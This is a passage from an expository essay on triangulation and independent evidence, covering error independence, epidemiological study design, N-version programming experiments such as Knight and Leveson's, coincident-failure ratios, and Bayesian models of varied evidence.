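where e₁ and e₂ are *error terms*, which stand for everything other than T that affects each result. T is a common cause of both results, so they tend to match. Once T is fixed, only the error terms can vary. If these are independent of each other, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, and T screens off the two results.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni expect the error terms to be independent when the methods work by different kinds of causal process. A random disturbance to one method then shouldn't affect the other. For example, a passing lorry may jolt the bathroom scale, but it won't change the length of the belt. A lasting bias in one method, such as the scale's error on carpet, also shouldn't make an error in the other more likely.

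This is a reason to expect independent errors, but it isn't proof. Netting and angling are different processes, but the hot week disturbed both. Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that methods can share errors in this way, and say that the more reason scientists have to suspect it, the less they should trust the agreement. Schupbach objects that the experiments scientists actually combine often share many possible faults, but for Kuorikoski and Marchionni full independence is an ideal that methods can approach by degrees. They also deny that scientists need a complete theory of their instruments to judge how the instruments fail. They report that neuroscientists came to trust one form of brain scanning after experiments in which electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain reliably showed up in the images.

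### Independent for one question only

That form of scanning, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where brain cells are active. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the tiny currents that brain cells produce when they communicate. According to Kuorikoski and Marchionni, the two methods are fairly independent ways of finding out whether a brain area is active, because they rely on different physical processes. But using either method to find out what the person is thinking or feeling requires the same hypothesis about what the area does, so the methods are not independent for that purpose.

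Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a volunteer is afraid, and she assumes that activity in a certain brain area is a sign of fear. The area also responds to surprise, so when the volunteer is surprised, both scans correctly show activity, and both lead her to conclude wrongly that he is afraid. The scans have separate sources of error when they measure brain activity, but using them to detect fear adds a source of error they share, which is the assumption that activity in this area means fear.

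The same difficulty arises in a case Kuorikoski and Marchionni take from economics. Economists have found that people in laboratory games often give up money to be fair or to punish unfairness. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, and many give something although they could keep it all. In the *ultimatum game*, the other player can refuse the offer, which leaves both with nothing, and people often refuse low offers. One explanation is that people have *social preferences*, meaning that they care about what others receive. But the behaviour could also be an artifact of the laboratory. The players may be following everyday habits that don't fit a one-off game with a stranger, or seeking approval, or trying to play the game "correctly".

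Some researchers have turned to brain scans as a second source of evidence. In a 2014 review, Ernst Fehr and Ian Krajbich found that social rewards activate much of the same brain circuitry as other rewards, and took this to support the view that social preferences are genuine. The philosopher Don Ross complained that many of these studies simply repeat well-known games with the players in a scanner. Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree that this can be a problem. If some other feature of the experiment provokes the players' emotions, it will affect both their choices and their scans, so scanning helps researchers avoid mistakes about what the players' brains are doing but not about what causes it.

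Kuorikoski and Marchionni suggest making the evidence more independent by changing the game, asking players about their motives, or altering their emotions directly with drugs. Two of the studies they cite gave players a benzodiazepine tranquilliser or the hormone oxytocin. The tranquilliser seems the weakest of these checks, because it could reduce rejections of low offers whether players reject them out of anger about unfairness or because the laboratory makes them anxious. Asking players is a better way to distinguish these explanations, since a player who was merely anxious would be unlikely to report anger at the other player, but people can be wrong about their own motives. Even if all the evidence agreed, it would show that social preferences exist in the laboratory, and Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that these preferences might not sustain generous behaviour elsewhere.

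### Separate failure modes and independent failures

Researchers who look for different causal processes usually want methods with different failure modes, but such methods don't necessarily fail independently in the statistical sense. Suppose a fox crosses a garden every night, and the owner tries to detect it with a camera and a microphone. Fog blocks the camera's view on one night in ten, and wind drowns out the microphone on one night in ten. The failure modes are different, but the failures aren't independent, because fog doesn't last in a strong wind. If fog and strong wind never occur on the same night, the camera and the microphone never fail together, whereas independent failures would coincide on one night in a hundred.

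Suppose instead that the only threat to either device is cold, which drains the camera's battery and ices up the microphone. The devices still fail in different ways. But if cold disables both on the same one night in ten, they fail together as often as either device would fail on its own.

Failures can also be independent when methods share a failure mode, because a shared failure mode doesn't require a common fault. Suppose the owner sets up two identical cameras in different corners of the garden, and each misses the fox only when a leaf sticks to its lens, which happens one night in ten. If leaves land on the two lenses independently, both cameras miss the fox on one night in a hundred, as Wimsatt's calculation predicts.

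The failures of the camera that fails in fog and the microphone that fails in wind are not independent, because whenever one has failed, the other is working. Yet this makes them the safest pair of the three. Strictly, then, independence is the wrong requirement for triangulation. The methods should rarely fail together, and independent failures are one way to achieve that, but failures that exclude each other are even better.

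### Unrelated biases, and opposite ones

Epidemiologists have turned similar ideas into practical advice. Munafò and Davey Smith (2018), in *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, describe an assay that measures cell activity by how much of a glowing protein the cells produce. If the compounds being tested also glow, every repetition will give the same misleading result. Munafò and Davey Smith recommend approaching a question in several ways whose assumptions, strengths and weaknesses are unrelated.

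Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define "unrelated" biases by their source as well as their type. A common type is *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the disease. In an observational study, the confounder may be a habit that nobody measured. In a randomised trial, confounding can arise if staff or patients subvert the random allocation. *Mendelian randomisation* compares people who have inherited different variants of a gene that affects the supposed cause, and the likely confounder is ancestry. Because these sources differ, confounding is unlikely to lead all three designs to the same wrong answer.

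Different designs can still share a bias, as Lawlor and colleagues show with research on whether LDL cholesterol causes heart disease. Statins lower LDL by blocking an enzyme, and variants in a gene called HMGCR have a similar effect on the same enzyme. If blocking the enzyme also affects the heart in some way that doesn't involve LDL, researchers will wrongly attribute that effect to LDL in both a statin trial and a genetic study of HMGCR. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise against triangulating with this pair, and suggest using genes that affect LDL by a different path. As with the brain scans, the problem depends on the question. The extra effect wouldn't cause an error if the researchers only wanted to know whether blocking the enzyme prevents heart disease.

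Lawlor and colleagues also don't count it as triangulation when researchers apply several statistical methods to the same data. The methods have different assumptions, but if the data contain measurement errors or lack an important confounder, the problem will affect every method. Similarly, Gupta and De (2026), in *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis*, run eleven analytical methods on one dataset and combine the outputs into a single score for each possible cause. They present the score as a way to decide which possibilities to investigate first. They rightly don't claim that it identifies causes, since a confounder missing from the data could raise several of the eleven outputs at once.

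*Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025) recommends finding the main weakness of the existing studies and then looking for evidence without it. Its example is the question of whether alcohol affects the risk of dementia. Medical records usually contain good information about people's other illnesses but little about their social circumstances, while surveys tend to have the opposite strengths. Records may also miss dementia in people who seldom see a doctor. A survey that tests everyone at intervals avoids that problem, but it can miss people who develop dementia and die between tests.

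Lawlor and colleagues add that triangulation works best when some of the biases push in opposite directions. As with fog and wind, this is better than independence. If X₁ and X₂ agree, then e₁ and e₂ must be equal. If the first method can only overestimate and the second can only underestimate, their errors can be equal only when both are zero. Agreement then rules out bias in either method, apart from chance variation. If the methods disagree, the true value lies between them.

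One of their examples is a study that compares people with bowel cancer to people without it to see whether some habit causes the disease. If the researchers compare the patients with healthy people, the patients may be more likely to recall habits they blame for their illness, which would make the habit look more dangerous than it is. The researchers could instead use patients with other cancers, who have as much reason to search their memories. But if the habit also causes some of those cancers, it will look less dangerous than it is. A similar result from both comparisons would suggest that neither bias had much effect.

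Real sets of studies are seldom this neat. Lawlor and colleagues re-examined a comparison of three kinds of evidence on whether lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease. All three suggested that it does, but a genetic study found the largest effect, observational studies a smaller one and drug trials the smallest. The likely biases in the observational studies and the trials would have exaggerated the effect, so they couldn't explain why those two estimates were lower than the genetic one. Lawlor and colleagues accept the original researchers' explanation that the risk falls further the longer a person's blood pressure has been low. The trials had followed people for about five years on average and the observational studies for about thirteen, while the genetic variants had acted since birth. This explanation is plausible and makes the three results broadly consistent. But the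 set falls short of Lawlor and colleagues' ideal, because none of the three had a known major bias towards underestimating the effect.

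## Do separately developed methods fail independently in practice?

Software engineers can run two programs on a million inputs, compare each output with the correct one, and count the inputs on which both fail. Epidemiologists can argue that two study designs have unrelated biases, but they can't make the same count because they don't know the true effects.

A spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original and fails on the same inputs, so it doesn't protect against failure the way a spare pump protects against wear. *N-version programming*, an idea from the late 1970s, is meant to solve this problem. Separate teams write N programs to one specification, the programs all run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together on only about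 three inputs in a million. Writing every program N times was expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, though The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have now made extra versions cheap.

By the 1980s, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Some advocates of this approach also wanted to use a second program for testing. Engineers would run both programs on many inputs and assume that an output was correct whenever the two matched. This is triangulation, and it works only if separately written programs seldom make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) points out that researchers in two earlier experiments had also taken agreement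 as proof of correctness, so they could have missed any errors that the programs shared.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which other researchers had already tried out, so Knight and Leveson could remove its ambiguities. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

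They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program had to produce 241 true-or-false results for each input, and it failed if any was wrong or if it crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate, from p₁ to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

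P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is a similar sum, with one term for each program. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126 inputs in a million. Two or more programs actually failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. The standard deviation of the expected count is about 11, so the result was about 100 standard deviations above it. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

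Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Irvine program failed on only 97 inputs, and one Virginia program failed on 94 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, the specification required a check on whether three radar points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

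Sharing a mistake didn't always make programs fail together. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics, but computers round numbers, so the comparison sometimes goes wrong in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, some faults that made programs fail on the same input looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the programs.

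One explanation for the shared faults is that some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students what they had found difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another explanation is that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

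### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students strongly objected. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that Knight and Leveson had measured only the quality of their own "casual programming process". They also cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which six teams each used a different programming language. Testing before acceptance revealed 82 faults, including only one identical pair.

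In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argue that the UCLA researchers' low count of identical faults doesn't establish that failures are independent, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers hadn't tested independence or published failure rates. Their specification was also 64 pages long and told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left the teams less room to differ.

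The complaint that the programming was casual is also weak. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had reported one. The UCLA programmers were also students, although they were paid and worked in pairs. The best evidence against the complaint is a larger experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities, 921,000 inputs and a development method close to UCLA's. Its results also ruled out independent failures, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was among the researchers.

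Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure, because two programs that are wrong in different ways don't outvote a correct third. Knight and Leveson reply that a system with no majority has still failed to do its job. That is a fair answer for an aircraft, but Joseph's distinction matters for triangulation, as it did for the trout from ten lakes. It made no difference in this experiment, though, since the figures stayed the same when Knight and Leveson took the votes separately on each of the 241 true-or-false results.

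Knight and Leveson accept that their result concerns one small problem and may not extend to others, and they never claimed that extra versions were useless. In their experiment, the average three-program system failed on 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than the average single program. But if all the programs had failed independently at the average rate, the rate for three-program systems would have been about 0.00015%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some of the three-program systems were less reliable than some of the single programs.

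Keeping teams apart can also do harm. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against developing separate software versions for its 777 because doing so would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers find errors in the requirements, which a second program written to the same requirements does not protect against.

### Why separate work is not enough

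Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why programs could fail together even if their programmers did not influence one another. They consider all the programs that programmers might write for a task, and define the *difficulty* of an input x, written θ(x), as the proportion of these programs that would fail on it. They treat separate development as choosing programs at random from this population, with no choice affecting another.

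On a particular input, each of two programs chosen in this way has a probability θ(x) of failing, and the probability that both fail is θ(x)². Their failures are therefore independent once the input is fixed. But a program has to handle many inputs, and the overall probability that both fail is the average of θ² across them. If E stands for an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, then

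Pr(both fail) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

Pr(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which is how often both would fail if their failures were independent. The second term, a variance, is the error in assuming independence. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, programs from this population fail together more often on average than independent ones would.

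Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.4. The average failure rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.049

Independent failures would coincide at a rate of 0.049², or about 0.0024. The actual rate is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0161

The probability that both programs fail is almost seven times higher than it would be if they failed independently. The difference of 0.0137 is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first program fails, there is an 82% chance that the input was a hard one, because hard inputs account for 0.04 of the total failure rate of 0.049. The chance that the second program also fails therefore rises from about 5% to 33%.

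Two methods can fail on the same cases even if neither was copied from the other. Suppose two clerks in different towns transcribe photographs of the same parish register. Both read the clean pages easily but often misread the water-stained ones. Comparing the transcripts will catch most slips on the clean pages, but it helps less with the stained pages, where the clerks make most of their mistakes.

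The same argument applies to machines. Drawing on earlier work by Hughes, Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, discusses an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well. Even if the pumps fail independently in any fixed set of conditions, over the life of the plant they can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent overall.

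Adding versions helps less than the independence calculation suggests. Eckhardt and Lee consider programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average, where no input makes more than 10% of them fail. Getting a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs would take five programs if failures were independent, but 17 when difficulty varies this much across inputs. On an input that most programs get wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a single program has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three 65%, and a majority of five 68%.

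### Choosing methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for instance with different programming languages or ways of testing. Each way of working, A and B, has its own population of programs, so an input can have one difficulty for A and another for B. On a fixed input x, the probability that both programs fail is θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives

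Pr(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average for A tend to be harder than average for B. If each input is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance is just the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

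Take the same numbers as before, but suppose that B's hard inputs are a different 10% from A's. Each method still has an average failure rate of 0.049. Now 80% of inputs are easy for both, 10% are hard only for A, and 10% are hard only for B, so the probability that both fail is

0.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0009

Independent failures would coincide at a rate of 0.0024. The table shows what happens when the hard inputs partly overlap.

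| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (all the hard inputs are shared) | 0.0161 | 6.7 times |
| 5% | 0.0085 | 3.5 times |
| 1% | 0.0024 | the same |
| None | 0.0009 | 0.37 times |

If 10% of inputs are hard for each of two methods, their failures are independent when 1% of inputs are hard for both, which is the overlap expected by chance. With less overlap, the methods fail together less often than independent methods would. Opposite biases offer a similar advantage, but they make the methods' wrong answers differ instead of making it rare for both to be wrong.

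For the parish register, a third clerk is therefore a poor choice if he works from the same photographs. A duplicate of the register with stains on different pages would be better, even if one of the original clerks had to transcribe it. Two sources with separate origins can still have the same hard cases, so a researcher most needs to know how well a second method works where the first tends to fail.

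Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They report that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in data from a different experiment, in which researchers planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that example contrived.

Deliberate variety can still help when the covariance is positive. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, E[θAθB] can't be greater than the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. The probability that a mixed pair fails together is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. If those two probabilities are equal, a mixed pair is no more likely to fail together than either same-method pair, and may be less likely to.

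However, mixing A and B can be a mistake if B is much worse than A. Suppose B fails on half of all inputs, whether they are easy or hard for A. The failures of A and B are then independent, but the two fail together at a rate of 0.049 × 0.5, or 0.0245. Two A programs fail together at a rate of only 0.0161, even though their failures are strongly dependent.

### The coincident-failure ratio

A simple way to measure dependence is the *coincident-failure ratio*, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* writes as ρ. It is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected under independence:

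ρ = Pr(A and B both fail) / (Pr(A fails) × Pr(B fails))

The ratio is 1 if failures are independent, above 1 if they coincide more often than independence predicts, and below 1 if they coincide less often. It equals B's probability of failing when A has failed, divided by B's overall probability of failing. The last column of the table gives this ratio for the invented methods. In Knight and Leveson's data, pooling all 351 pairs of programs gives a ratio of about 36. This is higher than the tenfold excess they found because an input on which eight programs fail counts once in their figure but as 28 pairs in the pooled ratio.

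When one program writes code and another checks it, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests calculating the ratio by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A checker that misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3.

The ratio is hard to interpret without the failure rates. If two methods each fail half the time, a ratio of 2 means that they always fail together. If each fails once in a thousand cases, a ratio of 2 means that when one fails, the other still works 99.8% of the time. The ratio also depends on the choice of test cases. An engineer who tested the earlier pair of programs only on easy inputs would find a ratio of 1, because those inputs are all equally difficult, and would miss the dependence that appears when hard inputs are included.

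Rare failures also make the ratio hard to estimate. One Irvine program failed on 260 of the million inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. If failures were independent, we would expect only about one coincidence with all nine Virginia programs combined, so finding none is almost no evidence that the program would be an especially good partner for them. The problem is far worse for critical aircraft systems, where the usual target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

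## What does confirmational independence require, and is varied evidence always stronger?

A researcher who gets the same result from two methods usually wants to know how much the second result adds to the first. Two results E₁ and E₂ are confirmationally independent with respect to a hypothesis H if learning either one doesn't change how much the other supports H.

The philosopher Elliott Sober published an article on independent evidence about a common cause in 1989. Fitelson generalized the idea in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2001). His account is Bayesian, meaning it represents degrees of belief as probabilities that change as results come in.

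### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose we measure support by the likelihood ratio. For someone who doesn't know E₂, the support that E₁ gives H is Pr(E₁ | H) / Pr(E₁ | ¬H). For someone who does know E₂, it is

Pr(E₁ | H & E₂) / Pr(E₁ | ¬H & E₂)

By the definition of conditional probability, the upper part of this fraction is

Pr(E₁ | H & E₂) = Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) / Pr(E₂ | H)

If the results are conditionally independent given H, then Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) equals Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H). Dividing by Pr(E₂ | H) leaves Pr(E₁ | H). If the results are also conditionally independent given ¬H, the same steps reduce the lower part to Pr(E₁ | ¬H). The support from E₁ is therefore the same whether or not E₂ is already known. Swapping E₁ and E₂ shows the same for E₂, so conditional independence is sufficient for confirmational independence.

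The proof doesn't work for every measure of support. In the earlier example, the first positive result raised the probability of H from 10% to 31%, and the second raised it to 64%. Measured by the rise in probability, the second result gave more support (33 points) than the first (21 points), although the two methods were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated. Fitelson argues that natural requirements on independent evidence rule out all but a very small class of Bayesian measures. According to Schupbach, Fitelson treats the link with conditional independence as a test that a good measure should pass, and doesn't claim to have proved it for every measure.

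Conditional independence isn't necessary, though. Take the earlier 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and the two 80%/20% methods, but now suppose that both methods detect the same 80 true hypotheses and share 45 false positives, instead of the 36 we would expect from unrelated errors. The results are not independent given either H or ¬H. Yet 80 of the 125 hypotheses that pass both tests are true, the same 64% as with unrelated errors.

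To see why, compare how often both methods are positive with how often they would be if their results were conditionally independent:

k(H) = Pr(E₁ & E₂ | H) / (Pr(E₁ | H) × Pr(E₂ | H))

k(¬H) is the same fraction with ¬H in place of H. The likelihood ratio of the two results together is then

(ratio of E₁) × (ratio of E₂) × k(H) / k(¬H)

In the example, k(H) = 0.8 / 0.64 and k(¬H) = 0.05 / 0.04. Both equal 1.25, so they cancel. Two results are confirmationally independent whenever k(H) and k(¬H) are equal, and conditional independence is the special case in which both are 1.

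### Independent support and independent failure

When H is false, a positive result is a failure, so k(¬H) is the coincident-failure ratio for false hypotheses. A common fault usually weakens the evidence from agreement by raising this ratio. With the 5% common fault from earlier, the first positive has a likelihood ratio of 3.4, but the second multiplies it by only 2.2.

Kuorikoski and Marchionni point out that the formal condition doesn't specify what the probabilities are attached to, or how a researcher could make it hold in practice. A microscopist can't tell by looking at two microscopes whether k(H) equals k(¬H), but she can look for something that would disturb both. Kuorikoski and Marchionni therefore add their causal account, on which methods with unrelated errors satisfy the condition.

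Two methods can provide independent support for a hypothesis without failing independently. The two methods that detect the same 80 true hypotheses also miss the same 20. This dependence doesn't weaken the support from two positives, but it makes two negatives slightly weaker evidence against H than one. A single negative from either method has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, while two negatives have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Confirmational independence is therefore a property of particular results, and a pair of methods can have it for positives but not for negatives.

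Two methods can also be confirmationally independent when their failures are correlated overall. Suppose two tests for a fault in lifts each miss half of the faulty lifts and wrongly flag 1% of the sound ones, and their errors are unrelated both among faulty lifts and among sound ones. Two positives are then confirmationally independent, with a combined likelihood ratio of 50 × 50, or 2,500. But if one lift in ten is faulty, the tests fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent overall. This happens because both tests fail more often on faulty lifts, much as some inputs were hard for every programmer. To judge agreement, we therefore need to check whether failures are independent among the true hypotheses and among the false ones separately, since pooling the two groups can make a good pair of methods look bad.

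### Climate models and pollen

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has proposed confirmational independence as the kind of diversity that makes agreement between climate models valuable. Schupbach reports that she points to 14 global climate models that all include rising greenhouse gas concentrations as a key cause of warming. She argues that their agreement lets us infer that these gases cause warming in the real world. Climate scientists often reason similarly. Schupbach cites a 2010 survey of six leading climate journals, which found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models to inspire confidence in their results.

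The criterion sets a high standard for such models, because a scientist who has seen 13 of them agree would have to learn as much from the fourteenth as from the first. If all 14 simplified clouds in the same way, and that simplification alone could produce the result, the later models would add less support than the first. That would weaken the argument from agreement, but not the other evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet.

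Schupbach objects that even textbook cases of triangulation don't meet the standard. Robert Brown first saw Brownian motion in pollen from *Clarkia pulchella*, and then in pollen from other plants. Perrin later cited both observations to support the hypothesis that there are invisible movements inside the fluid. But someone who has already seen several kinds of pollen move learns little about this hypothesis from seeing one more. If the hypothesis is false, the cause may be something in the pollen itself, such as a vital force, and then seeing one kind of pollen move makes it more likely that the next will move too.

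Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that if there are no movements in the fluid, there is a 40% chance that a vital force makes all pollen jiggle. If there is no such force either, each kind of pollen has a 20% chance of jiggling for its own reasons. The chance of seeing the first kind jiggle is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 52%. If there are movements in the fluid, every kind is certain to jiggle, so the first observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.52, or 1.9. Seeing a second kind jiggle multiplies this by only 1.2, because the first observation has already made a vital force the most likely alternative.

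Schupbach is right that results can be worth combining without being confirmationally independent, since a ratio of 1.2 is still more than 1. He also rejects the weaker view that methods are diverse to the extent that they come close to independence, because he sees no clear reason to think that less dependent experiments would have served Perrin better. One reason may be that they would have given him stronger combined evidence. If each kind of pollen still had a 52% chance of jiggling, but for unrelated reasons, the two observations together would have a ratio of 3.7 instead of 2.4. Dependence of this sort weakens the combined evidence even when scientists have enough other results to make up for it, as Perrin did with his many other experiments.

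### One detector or two

So far, dependence between two results has either cancelled out or weakened them. Most people would expect this. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, describe the view behind this expectation, the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence does. On a natural reading, positive results from several independent instruments should count for more than positive results from one. But Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, found that in their model it is sometimes better to use the same instrument twice.

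Suppose a homeowner wants to know whether a pipe runs under his lawn. He has a second-hand detector that works perfectly with probability 0.2. If it is broken, a loose wire makes it beep at random on 20% of passes, whether or not there is a pipe. He passes it over the lawn and it beeps. He can now make a second pass with the same detector, or borrow his neighbour's, which is just as likely to be broken.

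Of 1,000 such detectors, 200 work and 800 are broken. If there is a pipe, all 200 working detectors beep on both passes, and so do 32 of the broken ones (20% of 20% of 800). If there is no pipe, only those 32 beep twice. Two beeps from one detector therefore have a likelihood ratio of 232 / 32, or 7.25. On a single pass, 360 of the 1,000 detectors beep if there is a pipe and 160 if there isn't, a ratio of 2.25. If his detector and his neighbour's break independently, one beep from each has a ratio of 2.25 × 2.25, or 5.06, so a second pass with his own detector is the better choice.

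He gains more from a second beep from his own detector than from one from his neighbour's because it is also evidence that his detector works. A broken one would probably have stayed silent on one of the two passes. If he initially gave a pipe a 50% chance, his confidence that his detector works rises from 20% to 38% after the first beep and to 76% after the second. If the second beep had come from his neighbour's detector instead, that confidence would have risen only to 46%.

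Now suppose each broken detector has a stuck switch instead of a loose wire, which makes 20% of them beep constantly and leaves the other 80% permanently silent. The first beep is as strong evidence as before, but a second pass with the same detector can only repeat the first. Two beeps from the same detector still have a ratio of 2.25, so the homeowner should borrow his neighbour's.

| Beeps | Chance if there is a pipe | Chance if there is no pipe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a pipe, starting from 50% |
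|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 16% | 2.25 | 69% |
| Two from one detector, loose wire | 23.2% | 3.2% | 7.25 | 88% |
| One from each of two detectors | 13.0% | 2.6% | 5.06 | 84% |
| Two from one detector, stuck switch | 36% | 16% | 2.25 | 69% |

The detectors are equally likely to be broken in both versions, and a broken one is equally likely to beep on the first pass. The versions differ in whether repetition can expose the fault, because a loose wire produces inconsistent readings while a stuck switch produces the same reading every time.

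Bovens and Hartmann's reversal also needs a detector that the homeowner has little reason to trust. Let r be the probability that a detector works and a the probability that a broken one beeps. Claveau shows that with random faults, a single detector is better only if

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2

The left-hand side is the chance that a detector is broken and stays silent on a given pass, which is 0.64 here. The reversal is therefore impossible if at least half of detectors work, or if broken ones beep at least half the time. It also disappears if a broken detector repeats its first answer on more than about 13% of second passes and otherwise answers at random. The homeowner should then borrow his neighbour's detector.

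### How instruments fail in science

Claveau thinks that unreliable scientific evidence is usually more like the stuck switch. In his example, an economist wants to know whether long-lasting unemployment benefits help to explain France's high unemployment, and she finds a correlation between the two across industrial countries. The correlation may be misleading, perhaps because a third factor affects both. If she runs the calculation again on the same data, she will get the same number, and nobody would take that as a sign that her method is reliable. Claveau makes a similar point about the OPERA experiment. If the physicists had repeated it with an identical set-up and again found neutrinos travelling faster than light, their colleagues would not have been persuaded, because they already suspected a systematic bias.

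He therefore changes Bovens and Hartmann's model so that an unreliable source is always biased in the same direction. This covers researchers who search their data until they find the answer they want, and drug tests on animals that react differently from people. In this version, two fully independent sources are better than one source used twice, whatever the values of r and a.

The thesis can also fail when Claveau allows partial independence, which he measures on a scale from 0 (fully shared reliability) to 1 (full independence). If each detector has only a 5% chance of working, and 10% of broken detectors always beep, his formulas give two beeps a likelihood ratio of 1.5 at 0 on the scale, 3.1 at 0.8 and 2.3 at 1, so the evidence is stronger when the detectors are slightly less than fully independent.

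This exception may come from the scale. Claveau's formula fixes how often both detectors are in the same state, and the other probabilities have to adjust. In the example, lowering independence from 1 to 0.8 raises the chance that one detector works while the other is stuck on beeping from about 1% to 2.5%, which makes two beeps better evidence of a pipe. A simpler way to model partial dependence is to assume that the two detectors share their state with some probability and are otherwise independent. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, the ratio falls steadily from 2.3 to 1.5, so full independence gives the strongest evidence.

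The exceptions in Claveau's 2013 model also occur only when the sources are very likely to be unreliable, as Claveau and Grenier noted in 2019. In that model, more independence always means more support if each source has more than an 18% chance of being reliable.

Both models assume that a failed instrument provides no information at all, but many failed instruments still provide some. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms low on carpet gives the wrong weight, but its readings still rise and fall with the man's real weight. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) replaces the assumption with a different model of reliable and unreliable instruments. In a short companion piece, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes conclude from the comparison that the value of consistent results depends on how we model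 unreliability. As the two detectors illustrate, a researcher has to know how the first instrument is likely to fail before she can say whether a second instrument is worth more than a second reading.

### Hudson's case against convergence

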